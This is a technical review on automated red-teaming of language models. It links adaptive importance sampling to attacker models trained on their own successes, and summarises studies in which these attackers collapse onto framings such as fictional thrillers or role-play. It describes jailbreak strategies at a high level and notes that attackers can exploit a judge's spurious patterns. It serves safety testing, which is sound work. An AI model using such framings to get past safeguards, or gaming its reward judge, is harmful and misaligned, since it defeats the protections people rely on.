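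In the two-region example, a proposal with a 10% share from *p* draws from B with a probability of about one in 10,000. The table compares 10,000 draws from each sampler.

| Sampler | Chance of finding B | Weight of a draw in B | True standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adapted proposal only | 1% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 90% adapted, 10% from *p* | about 63% | 9.9 | 0.001 |
| *p* only | over 99.9% | 1 | 0.00045 |

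One hit on B now adds about 0.001 to the estimate, bringing it to the correct value of 0.002. The draw in B has a weight of 9.9 and the draws in A have a combined weight of about 10, so the next refit would split the proposal evenly between the regions, which is ideal. But about 37% of runs still miss B, and those runs again give half the true rate with a tiny reported error. To find B in 95% of runs, the sampler would need about 30,000 draws.

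The mixture is much less likely to find rarer failures. If B had a probability of one in a million in use, the 1,000 draws from *p* would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about 30 million draws in total, 3 million from *p*. The cap on weights still holds, but it has no effect on a region the sampler never reaches. Draws from *p* find a failure no faster than the same number of ordinary uses would.

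The cap also guarantees only that the mixture won't be much worse than ordinary sampling. If *q* alone would have been excellent, adding draws from *p* can make the estimate less accurate. Owen and Zhou showed in 2000 how to limit this loss with control variates, quantities with known averages that reveal part of the sampling error. The averages are known here because each component's probabilities sum to one. As Owen presents the result, if component *j* has a share α*ⱼ* of *n* draws and a variance of σ*ⱼ*² per draw on its own, the mixture's variance is at most the smallest value of σ*ⱼ*²/(*n*α*ⱼ*). The mixture therefore does at least as well as its best component would with only its own share of the draws, even if nobody knows in advance which component is best.

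He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, note that equal shares give the best worst-case guarantee but are conservative when there are many components, so they optimise the shares instead. All of these guarantees are relative to the proposals in the list, so being nearly as good as the best component is little help if none of them reaches B. Owen cites work on a power grid with about 5,000 ways to fail and suggests giving each failure mechanism its own component, but limits this to mechanisms "that we know of".

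### What the convergence results guarantee

Douc and colleagues proved that population Monte Carlo's estimates approach the truth as the number of draws per round grows without limit, for any fixed number of rounds. They assume that each component of the proposal can move from almost any part of the target distribution to almost any other. A one-in-a-million chance of such a move satisfies this kind of assumption, and the theorem doesn't give the number of draws needed. It also doesn't cover a sampler that keeps the same small number of draws and runs for more rounds.

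The same paper found that the simplest updating rule doesn't improve with repetition. As the number of draws grows, the rule gives every component an equal share, however good or bad it is. A refined rule gives every component partial credit for each draw, according to how likely that component was to have produced it, and converges to the best available mixture, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

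Cornuet and colleagues couldn't prove that their method converges when used as they recommend. Recomputing old weights makes those weights depend on later draws, so the usual argument for unbiasedness no longer applies. They proved convergence only for the case where the number of draws in the last round grows without limit and the earlier rounds stay fixed.

### How often adaptation fails

Cappé, Douc and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling in General Mixture Classes*, measured how often adaptation goes wrong with a limited number of draws. Their target distribution had two equal Gaussian bumps in ten dimensions, 12.6 standard deviations apart. The sampler started from a broad Gaussian. In each of 20 rounds, it drew 5,000 points and refitted a mixture of three Gaussians. They ran each of four versions 100 times and sorted the outcomes into four groups:

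- **Excellent:** the mixture fits both bumps separately.
- **Good:** the mixture settles on one wide Gaussian that covers both.
- **Mediocre:** the final proposal is not significantly better than the starting one.
- **Disastrous:** the proposal covers only one bump, becomes far too narrow, or causes numerical errors.

The defensive versions always took 10% of their draws from the starting distribution. The versions with shared credit used the refined updating rule.

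| Version | Disastrous | Mediocre | Good | Excellent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 55 | 0 | 33 | 12 |
| Defensive | 13 | 51 | 30 | 6 |
| Shared credit | 18 | 1 | 70 | 11 |
| Defensive and shared credit | 5 | 11 | 76 | 8 |

On its own, the defensive share mostly turned disasters into mediocre results. It cut disasters from 55 to 13, but the number of good or excellent outcomes also fell, from 45 to 36. Shared credit raised that number to 81, probably because every component could learn from all 5,000 draws instead of only its own. With 20,000 draws per round, the plain version failed in only 7 runs out of 100, and both versions with shared credit always reached a good or excellent result.

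The failures can be hard to detect from inside a run. Cappé and colleagues recommend monitoring the evenness of the weights and stopping when it levels off or gets close to its maximum. A proposal that fits one bump perfectly would pass this check, because all its draws would have nearly the same weight. Owen quotes a rule that the number of draws needed grows roughly as the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and proposal. This divergence is 80 between the two bumps, so a proposal on one bump would need more than 10³⁴ draws to describe the other.

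Adaptation can also fail when there is only one region to find. In *Robust Covariance Adaptation in Adaptive Importance Sampling*, El-Laham, Elvira and Bugallo (2018) started a sampler far from a single ten-dimensional Gaussian. A few of the 500 draws in a round held nearly all the weight, so the refit based the proposal's width on those few points. The proposal shrank almost to a single point, still far from the target. Their fix flattens the weights used to calculate the width when the effective sample size is low, but still uses the original weights to move the proposal. With this change, the proposal took about 40 rounds to get as close to the target as it ever did.

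### How quickly the broad share can shrink

A fixed defensive share diverts draws from the adapted proposal in every round, including late ones when that proposal may already be good. Delyon and Portier (2020), in *Safe adaptive importance sampling*, let the share shrink over time. Their proposal combines a smoothed version of all past weighted draws with a heavy-tailed "safe" distribution, which often produces extreme values. They proved that if the safe share falls to zero slowly enough, the proposal converges to the target everywhere, and the estimates become as accurate, in the limit, as if the sampler had drawn from the target from the start. The proof requires a smooth target and a safe distribution with much heavier tails than the target's, so that the sampler can reach every part of the target from the beginning.

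The share of draws from the safe distribution has to fall very slowly. Delyon and Portier warn that a rapid decrease makes the sampler likely to miss important parts of the target. They suggest making the share proportional to *n*^(−1/(4+*d*)) after *n* draws in *d* dimensions. In their experiments, the first 10,000 draws came entirely from the safe distribution. In twelve dimensions, their formula still gives it about 21% of the draws after 200,000.

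They also tested the method on targets with two bumps in up to twelve dimensions. After 200,000 draws, its squared error was at least ten times lower than that of the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed for exploring targets with several bumps. But the bumps were at most about 5.5 standard deviations apart, so this was an easier problem than the one Cappé and colleagues set. The proof also doesn't carry over to attackers that write prompts, because it is unclear what a smooth target or a heavy-tailed distribution would mean for text.

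### Missed failure regions in engineering

Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they estimate how often a structure or machine will fail. They run a computer model of the system under randomly chosen loads and other conditions and count the failures. The probability of failure is often between one in 10,000 and one in a billion, and the failures may lie in several separate regions.

In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) address samplers that commit too early to some of these regions. They propose a mixture whose components all pass through one normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes simple distributions into complicated ones. They note that regions the current mixture doesn't explore "may receive little or no gradient information", so training may do little to move the mixture towards them.

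The method combines several countermeasures. Early in training, near-failures count as partial failures, and the mixture's target distribution is flatter than the final one. A repulsion term rewards each component for differing from the mixture as a whole, which discourages components from settling on the same region. The recommended schedule takes 30% to 50% of early draws from a broad Cauchy distribution and reduces this to between 5% and 15% by the end.

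Sampling from a Cauchy distribution can find failures that draws from *p* would almost never reach, because a Cauchy has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. In Owen's example with two normal variables, a given variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws from *p*. With standard Cauchy variables, it would exceed 6 in about 5% of draws. This advantage depends on the failures lying at extreme values.

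In one of Helal and Elvira's tests, the failures lay in four separate, equally probable regions. A mixture with two components had a relative error of 0.51 with 50 draws per training round, and still 0.38 with 1,000. With four components, the errors were 0.033 and 0.014. A sampler that covered only two of the four regions would have an error of about 0.5, which may be roughly what happened with two components. But extra components don't always help. On another problem with four branches and 50 draws per round, the error was 0.182 with four components and 0.083 with two. The best number therefore depends on how many failure regions there are, which a tester may not know.

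Their results also show that repeated runs can produce similar but wrong estimates. In a 51-dimensional test, the true failure probability was 1.37 in 100,000. REIN, an earlier method that also uses a normalizing flow, gave an average estimate of 0.30 in 100,000 over 100 runs, less than a quarter of the true value, with a reported spread of only 3.3%. The new method averaged 1.36 in 100,000 with a spread of 7.4%. REIN's reported average logarithmic error is too large to be consistent with its average estimate and spread, so the exact size of its error is uncertain.

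Helal and Elvira kept the repulsion strength the same in every experiment, so their results don't separate its effect from that of the broad draws or the other measures. The broad draws also stop when training ends, and the final estimate uses only the learned mixture, without a defensive share to cap the weights. The estimate will therefore probably miss any region that the mixture failed to learn.

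## How the training update turns a small advantage into dominance

An adaptive sampler can lose a failure region because it never samples from that region. An attacker trained on its own successes can also lose attacks that it samples regularly and that still work, because other attacks work slightly more often.

### Refitting to successes, round after round

Take the simplest loop, repeated fine-tuning on successes, and assume an unlimited number of attacks and a perfect fit. If the attacker writes attack *x* with probability *q*ₜ(*x*) in round *t*, and the attack succeeds with probability *s*(*x*), its probability in the next round is

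*q*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *q*ₜ(*x*)*s*(*x*) / *S*ₜ

where *S*ₜ is the success rate for the whole round. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) derives this kind of result for models that train on their own accepted answers: with unlimited data, the best fit is exactly the distribution of accepted samples. Dividing by *S*ₜ rescales every attack equally, so after *T* rounds

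*q*_T(*x*) ∝ *q*₀(*x*) · *s*(*x*)^*T*

In a hypothetical example, an attacker starts with equal numbers of role-play attacks, which succeed 30% of the time, and translation attacks, which succeed 20% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the odds of role-play over translation by 1.5.

| Rounds of training | Role-play share | Translation share | Attack success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
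| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 11.6% | 28.8% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 30.0% |

After ten rounds, translation attacks still work one time in five, but the attacker has almost stopped writing them. This shift has raised its overall success rate by less than five percentage points.

The success rate in this loop can rise only through such shifts, because no individual attack improves. Each round's gain equals the variance of *s*(*x*) across the current attacks divided by the average of *s*(*x*). In the first round of the example, that is 0.0025/0.25, or one percentage point. The gains stop when all remaining attacks succeed equally often. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves a similar lower bound on the gain for models retrained on outputs that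 people selected.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the same loop in image generators that train on pictures their users picked. If users choose from very many candidates, each round multiplies a picture's probability by a factor that depends only on its quality, as *s*(*x*) does here. If they choose from *K* candidates, no picture's probability can grow more than *K*-fold in a round, so a small *K* slows the process. In the long run, the generator produces only the highest-quality pictures it could produce at the start, in their original proportions.

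An experiment in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) is consistent with this. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 samples and trained on 2,500 selected from them. Its quality and diversity fell most when a single reward guided the selection, and held up best with an even mixture of three rewards.

### Importance weights keep the goal fixed

The cross-entropy method also refits its proposal to successful draws, but it first weights each one by *p*(*x*)/*q*ₜ(*x*). The refit therefore aims at

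*q*ₜ(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*ₜ(*x*)] · *s*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*s*(*x*)

The current proposal cancels out, so the target is the same in every round. If both families were equally common in use, the target would be 60% role-play and 40% translation.

Success-only training omits the weights, so it trains toward *q*ₜ(*x*)*s*(*x*), which already reflects the selection from all earlier rounds. By round ten, the share of translation attacks is falling mostly because it fell in earlier rounds.

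A developer who doesn't know *p* could instead weight the successes by *q*₀(*x*)/*q*ₜ(*x*), which would keep the goal at *q*₀(*x*)*s*(*x*). The developer can get both probabilities from the models. But for long attacks, the weights could vary as widely as they do in a high-dimensional particle filter.

### Attacks that always work or never work

The compounding disappears if every attack either always works or never does. Then *s*(*x*) is 1 or 0, and raising it to a power changes nothing. The first refit removes all the failures, and the attacks that work keep their original relative proportions from then on. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the resulting distribution the filtered model. Any further narrowing must come from finite samples or from the way the model generalises.

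If the attacker pools its successes, random variation from finite sampling takes many rounds to eliminate a family. When two equally good families start level and share 500 successes per round, one of them disappears after about 700 rounds on average. With eight successes per round, this takes about eleven rounds. Chance could therefore matter within a run of 24 passes if the attacker learned about each request separately, but it would then tend to settle on different families for different requests.

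Generalisation can restore the compounding. Suppose that 30% of possible role-play texts always work, 20% of translation texts always work, and the rest never do. After one round, a perfect learner would write only working texts, split 60 to 40 between role-play and translation, and then stop changing. A real attacker can't learn exactly which texts work. If it learns only that role-play did better, 30% of its new role-play texts and 20% of its new translation texts work, so the odds of role-play over translation grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, as before.

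In Tava's experiments, the target decodes at temperature zero, meaning it picks the most likely token at each step, so the same attack should nearly always get the same verdict. This is close to the always-or-never case for individual texts, but not for families of texts. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored attacks on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of pass or fail, which makes exact ties rarer even between individual texts.

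### What the KL penalty allows

If *q*₀ is the starting model, *r*(*x*) is the average reward for attack *x* and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the attacker should maximise

Σ *q*(*x*)*r*(*x*) − β · KL(*q* ‖ *q*₀)

where KL(*q* ‖ *q*₀) is the sum of *q*(*x*) log[*q*(*x*)/*q*₀(*x*)]. To find the best *q*, define *q*\*(*x*) = *q*₀(*x*)exp(*r*(*x*)/β)/*Z*, with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

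β log *Z* − β · KL(*q* ‖ *q*\*)

The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *q*\*. The optimum is therefore

*q*(*x*) ∝ *q*₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets such training as updating a prior belief, *q*₀, with the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

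The formula resembles the power law for refitting. Ferbach and colleagues showed that *T* rounds of retraining give the same result as this optimum when β = 1/*T* and the reward is, in our notation, log *s*(*x*). Retraining for more rounds is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty.

For any two attacks, the log-odds at the optimum equal the starting log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that two attacks with equal rewards therefore keep their starting odds, whatever β is. Weakening the penalty doesn't improve the odds of a rare attack relative to a common one that works equally well.

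When rewards are unequal, the odds depend strongly on β. With pass-or-fail rewards, *r*(*x*) equals *s*(*x*), so the rewards for role-play and translation differ by 0.1. A β of 0.1 then gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of role-play. At 0.005, the value in Tava's experiments, the odds are about 500 million to 1. The gap of 0.1 is realistic, since Tava found that attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the rest.

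A weaker penalty (a lower β) can also help a better attack overtake a more common one. If an attack starts out 100 times rarer than another but succeeds 10 percentage points more often, it becomes the more likely of the two only if β is below about 0.022. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation of such a pair, the formula predicted a switch at about 0.132, and the optimised model switched somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

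*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the KL penalty as a guarantee against mode collapse, because the optimum gives every possible action a probability above zero. The mathematics is right, but those probabilities can be too small to matter in any realistic run. The support condition in importance sampling has the same limitation.

#### Penalising in the other direction

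KL divergence isn't symmetric. The usual penalty averages over what the trained attacker writes, so it charges little for abandoning an attack. The other direction, KL(*q*₀ ‖ *q*), averages over what the starting model writes and charges heavily for abandoning anything it used to produce. GX-Chen and colleagues give the optimum in that case as

*q*(*x*) = β*q*₀(*x*) / (Λ − *r*(*x*))

where the constant Λ exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again keep their starting odds. The table applies both formulas to the role-play and translation example.

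| β | Translation share, usual penalty | Translation share, other direction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.005 | about 2 in a billion | 2.4% |
| 0.001 | effectively none | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty's direction matters less than its strength and the size of the reward gap. They judge each direction by whether all the good answers end up with high probability, and neither achieves that when β is small. But a 2.4% share is very useful for finding failures, because an attacker that writes 1,536 attacks per pass would find about seven working translation attacks in each one.

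*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that neither direction prevents models from collapsing onto a few strategies and that the second is vulnerable to excessive rewards. It also supports treating whole families as single units, because if the mix of texts within each strategy is the same for both models, the divergence between their texts equals the divergence between their mixes of strategies.

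### Gradient steps favour the more common attack

The KL optimum is where training would end if it ran perfectly. Actual training takes many small gradient steps, which may not reach that optimum and can narrow the range of attacks even when the optimum would not.

Suppose that the attacker chooses among a few attacks. Each has an adjustable score *z*ᵢ, and its probability *q*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ), a rule called softmax. A gradient step on the average reward changes each score at the rate

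*q*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

where the advantage *a*ᵢ is the attack's reward minus the current average. The log-odds between two attacks are *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ, so they change at the rate *q*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ*a*ⱼ. If both attacks work equally well and better than average, their advantages are equal and positive, and the more common one gains. The attacker samples it more often, and each success raises its score by the same amount.

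For example, suppose attack A has a probability of 20%, attack B has 10%, and both always work. The other 70% goes to a third option that never works. Keeping only the successes would leave the odds of A over B at 2 to 1 permanently. Exact gradient steps, without sampling noise, instead raise the odds to about 5 to 1 by the time the success rate reaches 90%, and to about 14 to 1 at 99%.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derived this rule in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that collapse is inevitable when training maximises average reward. In the example, B's share keeps falling towards zero, but more and more slowly, because the advantage shrinks as failures become rare. Stopping early therefore preserves some variety. Their claim that the rule holds regardless of KL regularisation is true only for the part of the gradient that comes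 from reward. A KL penalty adds an opposing force, and the optimum with that penalty would keep A and B at 2 to 1, though training may not reach it.

In practice, training often concentrates on one output even when others earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to pick randomly between 1 and 2, with the same reward for both. Across several KL penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimum under the KL penalty would have kept the starting odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, the training path must have caused most of the collapse. In a simpler test by Sinha and colleagues, an agent moved around a grid with four equally rewarding regions. Standard training put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus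 for randomness.

Dymetman's toy experiment shows one reason why the optimum may be out of reach. A tiny model generates sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model's choice of third digit can't depend on the first, so it can't reproduce the ideal spread over all nine. It can pass every time only by restricting what it generates, for example by repeating one digit.

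At a β of 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The model's blindness to the first digit explains why it dropped the six other passing sequences, which would have made up about 49% of the ideal mix, but not why it also dropped 111 and 222 at the lower β. A model that kept all three repeated sequences would pass just as often and stay closer to the starting model, so it would score higher on the training objective, but the gradient steps did not reach that solution.

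Dymetman also tried a version that took both earlier digits as input and so could represent the ideal spread. With a weak penalty it still collapsed, because the early steps pushed it towards a single answer before it could spread out. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse, so the result depends on the order of training as well as the final setting.

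### What group-relative training changes

Both Tava and Bullwinkel and colleagues use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares the attacks on one request with one another. If attack *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ

where *r̄* is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. In practice, a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. GRPO then maximises the average, over the tokens of all the attacks, of

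min(ρ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*k*

ρ is the token's probability under the updated attacker divided by its probability at the start of the update. The clip function keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 when ε is 0.2. *k* is an estimate of the KL divergence at that token.

With pass-or-fail rewards, an attack's advantage depends only on whether it succeeds and how many attacks in its group succeed. If one attack out of 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight succeed, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. If 15 succeed, each success gets 0.26 and the single failure gets −3.87.

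This makes it hard for an unusual attack to survive late in training. Suppose that 15 attacks on a request follow a well-tested pattern and all succeed, while the sixteenth is new and works half the time. If the new attack succeeds, all 16 rewards are equal and no attack gets any credit. If it fails, it gets a credit of −3.87. The update can therefore lower the new attack's probability but never raise it, even though the attack exposes a real weakness half the time.

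Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what GRPO would do without clipping if every round reached its optimum. The result is the KL formula with the advantage in place of the reward. The advantages of a successful and a failed attack then differ by 1/√(*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the success rate on that request in the previous round. This difference is 2 when half the attacks work and about 10 when 1% or 99% do, so the same β acts like a penalty half as strong as it would with the reward itself in the first case, and about a tenth as strong in the second.

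In Mroueh's formula, each round reweights the original model rather than the latest one, so the odds between equally rewarded attacks don't compound. The odds can still become extreme when success rates differ. In the role-play and translation example, dividing by the initial standard deviation of about 0.43 widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.23. With a β of 0.005, the odds in favour of role-play would be about 10²⁰ to 1, compared with 500 million to 1 without the division.

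No real run gets that far. Tava's attacker takes at most 64 small steps per pass, and clipping limits the benefit of large changes in each update. The average and standard deviation are noisy because they come from only 16 attacks, and they change between requests and rounds. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that GRPO's penalty may in effect estimate the divergence in the other direction, which would leave the weaker family a much larger share. The formula therefore predicts which attacks gain and how strongly β matters, but not how quickly the attacker narrows or where it ends up.

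### Where the sampling analogy holds

Training on successes works like resampling in a particle filter and refitting in adaptive importance sampling. All three multiply the current probability of an attack or guess by a measure of how well it did, and update only on the samples they drew.

The biggest difference from the power law is that all of a language model's attacks depend on the same parameters, so one update affects many of them. This can speed up narrowing, as when a pattern that works on easy requests spreads to all requests. It can also revive a rare kind of attack that resembles a successful one, or combine familiar elements into an attack the starting model would hardly ever have written. Neither can happen under the power law, where an attack's probability depends only on its own starting probability and success rate.

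A noisy judge causes more trouble in the training loop than in a sampler with a fixed goal. If the judge wrongly marks 30% of the attacks in a harmless family as successful, that family displaces a genuine one with a 20% success rate, just as role-play displaced translation. With importance weights, the same mistake would distort the results but wouldn't compound over the rounds. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models* that giving the judge's score too much weight would probably lead the attacker to exploit spurious patterns in the judge. They average the score over several replies from the target, which reduces random noise but not consistent errors.

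The target may also train between rounds. The power *s*(*x*)^*T* then becomes a product of the success rates from each round, which can reverse the narrowing. Suppose that after ten rounds the target learns to resist role-play, whose success rate falls to 5%, while translation stays at 20%. The odds then shift towards translation by a factor of four per round, and the two families are equally likely again after about three rounds. After ten rounds, an attacker writing 1,536 attacks per pass would still find about five working translation attacks in each pass. After twenty rounds, it would find only one about every eleven passes, so the recovery might not start for a long time.

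Finally, an importance sampler is meant to produce an unbiased estimate and an attacker usually isn't, so the theorems about variance and effective sample size don't measure how well an attacker does its job. But if the developer reports the attacker's success rate as a measure of risk in use, that rate is an estimate without the weights that would correct for the attacker's tendency to write some prompts more often than others.

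## How much trained attackers narrow, and where in the loop it starts

In theory, an attacker trained on its own successes should come to favour whatever works slightly more often and gradually drop the rest. Researchers can't tell from the formulas how fast a real attacker does this, so they have had to measure it. Most attackers they trained only to succeed narrowed clearly. The narrowing seems to begin between the judge's verdict and the next batch of attacks, but nobody has yet shown that the loop is self-reinforcing.

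### The first trained attackers

Perez and colleagues compared several ways of producing test questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier counted the offensive replies. The table gives two of their four measures of variety. Self-BLEU measures how closely a question's wording matches the most similar of 1,000 other questions, so a higher score means more repetition.

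| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting alone | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Prompting with earlier successes as examples | 7.7 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
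| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Paid human testers | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

Among the automated methods, each gain in success came with a loss of variety. Most of that loss came from lowering the KL weight from 0.4 to 0.35, which doubled the success rate and nearly halved the share of unique sequences. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if they were invisible often drew an offensive reply. With the heaviest KL penalty, the attacker was about as successful as the human testers and only somewhat more repetitive. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to destroy variety, but this attacker succeeded only a third as often as the one trained at 0.3.

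A smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, improved without measurable narrowing. Perez and colleagues put earlier questions in its prompt as examples, favouring successful ones more and more strongly. The share of offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU stayed at about 33. But the share of the attacker's questions that were offensive also rose, from 7% to 36%. The examples all came from a fixed pool written by the untrained model, so the attacker's new successes never fed back into later rounds.

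Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, rewarded their attacker both for succeeding and for varying its prompts. With both rewards, the attacker drew toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a small language model, in 31% of attempts, compared with under 1% when the model wrote unprompted. When they removed the diversity reward, the attacker wrote almost nothing but the words "would" and "you", and none of the replies were toxic. In a similar experiment aimed at making a version of GPT-3 write false statements, the attacker without the diversity reward wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

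The attacker that repeated "would" and "you" became less varied but no more successful, so it can't have been narrowing toward attacks that worked. Its training may have failed, or it may have found text that the classifier behind its reward scored wrongly. Some published cases of mode collapse may also be training failures, and reporting the success rate alongside the loss of variety helps distinguish them from cases where the attacker narrowed toward attacks that worked.

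Casper and colleagues still saw some collapse with the diversity reward in place. They trained two attackers against GPT-2-xl with the same reward. The published samples from one mostly concern women and men, while those from the other concern gay people and the police. The two runs differed only by random variation, so chance probably influenced which topics dominated. However, they published only five samples from each run.

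### Collapse onto fictional framings

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar collapse with newer models and with GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier. They trained attackers with 7 to 14 billion parameters against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. A separate copy of GPT-4.1 judged each reply for relevance, harm and detail, and each attack for coherence and faithfulness to the request. In further runs, they continued training an attacker trained this way alongside a smaller target that was also learning.

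Training raised the largest attacker's single-message success rate, the usual measure, from 23.3% to 79.1% on requests held out from training. But the attacker came to present almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel. A KL weight of 0.1, twenty times the weight in Tava's experiments, didn't prevent this.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then tried to preserve variety by controlling entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens. One method added a bonus to the training objective whenever average entropy fell below a cap, but only for the first five tokens of an attack, where the attacker usually commits to a framing. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescaled the contributions of individual tokens so that each update left total entropy roughly unchanged. They trained three attackers for 200 steps each,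 one with each method and one with neither, and sampled eight attacks per request.

| Measure after training | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed almost nothing, and its attacker still wrote about thrillers. The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. It was also hard to tune. Raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made entropy explode, and the attacks became incoherent.

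Token entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are. An attacker that chooses evenly among four framings has log 4, or about 1.4 nats, more entropy per attack than an otherwise similar attacker that always uses one. Over 100 tokens, that is only 0.014 nats per token, compared with measured values of 1.0 to 1.6, so the single-framing attacker can easily make up the difference by varying its word choice. Over the first five tokens alone, the choice of framing could add up to 0.28 nats per token, which may be why the bonus had more effect there.

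The attacker trained with the bonus presented its requests as documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work, as well as novels. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged from reading samples that these were surface variations on one strategy, because all of them put the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. If a target had learned to resist novels but not training courses, though, the two would count as separate failure modes, and the added variety would be useful.

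They conclude that the reward causes the collapse, because it favours any framing that works reliably and adds nothing for finding others. Their comparison supports only the narrower claim that these two entropy controls don't fix the collapse. It doesn't measure how much variety training removed, because it omits the untrained attacker.

### Three runs of 24 updates

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the first of Tava's two studies, makes the missing comparison. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, which was also Bullwinkel and colleagues' largest attacker, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. Tava ran the loop three times with different random seeds, with 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates in each run.

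After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests that it never trained on. Tava converted the attacks into embeddings and measured attack diversity retention, or ADR:

ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*ᵣ(*u*) / Σ *d*ᵣ(0)

Here *d*ᵣ(*u*) is the average distance between the attacks on request *r* after *u* updates, and *d*ᵣ(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means the attacks on a given request are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. Tava's test for narrowing, set before training began, required ADR and its whole 95% interval to lie below 0.75 while attacks became more successful.

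All three runs met the test at the end, with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from nearly zero to between 58% and 85%. Tava always measured this against the untrained target, so the target's learning doesn't affect the figures. By the last update, attacks had become more alike on at least 22 of the 25 requests with enough valid attacks to compare. Between 13% and 21% of attack pairs were near-duplicates, up from under 5%, so most attacks on a request still differed noticeably.

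Tava stopped the runs after seeing that the latest readings were below 0.75, so the final intervals look more certain than they are. Earlier checks, after 8 and 16 updates, had all failed the test. But stopping early mainly affects whether the runs passed the 0.75 mark. The drop of nearly 40% in all three runs is too large and consistent to be explained by when Tava stopped them.

Variety sometimes rose at first. In one run, ADR jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In another, it reached 1.66 after the second. The refitting rule from the previous section can produce such a rise. Suppose that 90% of an attacker's output is translation attacks, which work 20% of the time, and 10% is role-play attacks, which work 30% of the time. Training on successes makes the two equally common after five or six rounds, and role-play starts to crowd out translation only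 after that. Tava's untrained attackers may have been in a similar position, since 13 of their 20 successes were requests for the content in another format, such as a summary or a translation. Early readings were also erratic, so part of the rise may be noise.

The attacks also grew longer, nearly doubling in two of the runs. Longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Length therefore explains some of the decline, but not most of it.

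### What a fixed target and a lower learning rate changed

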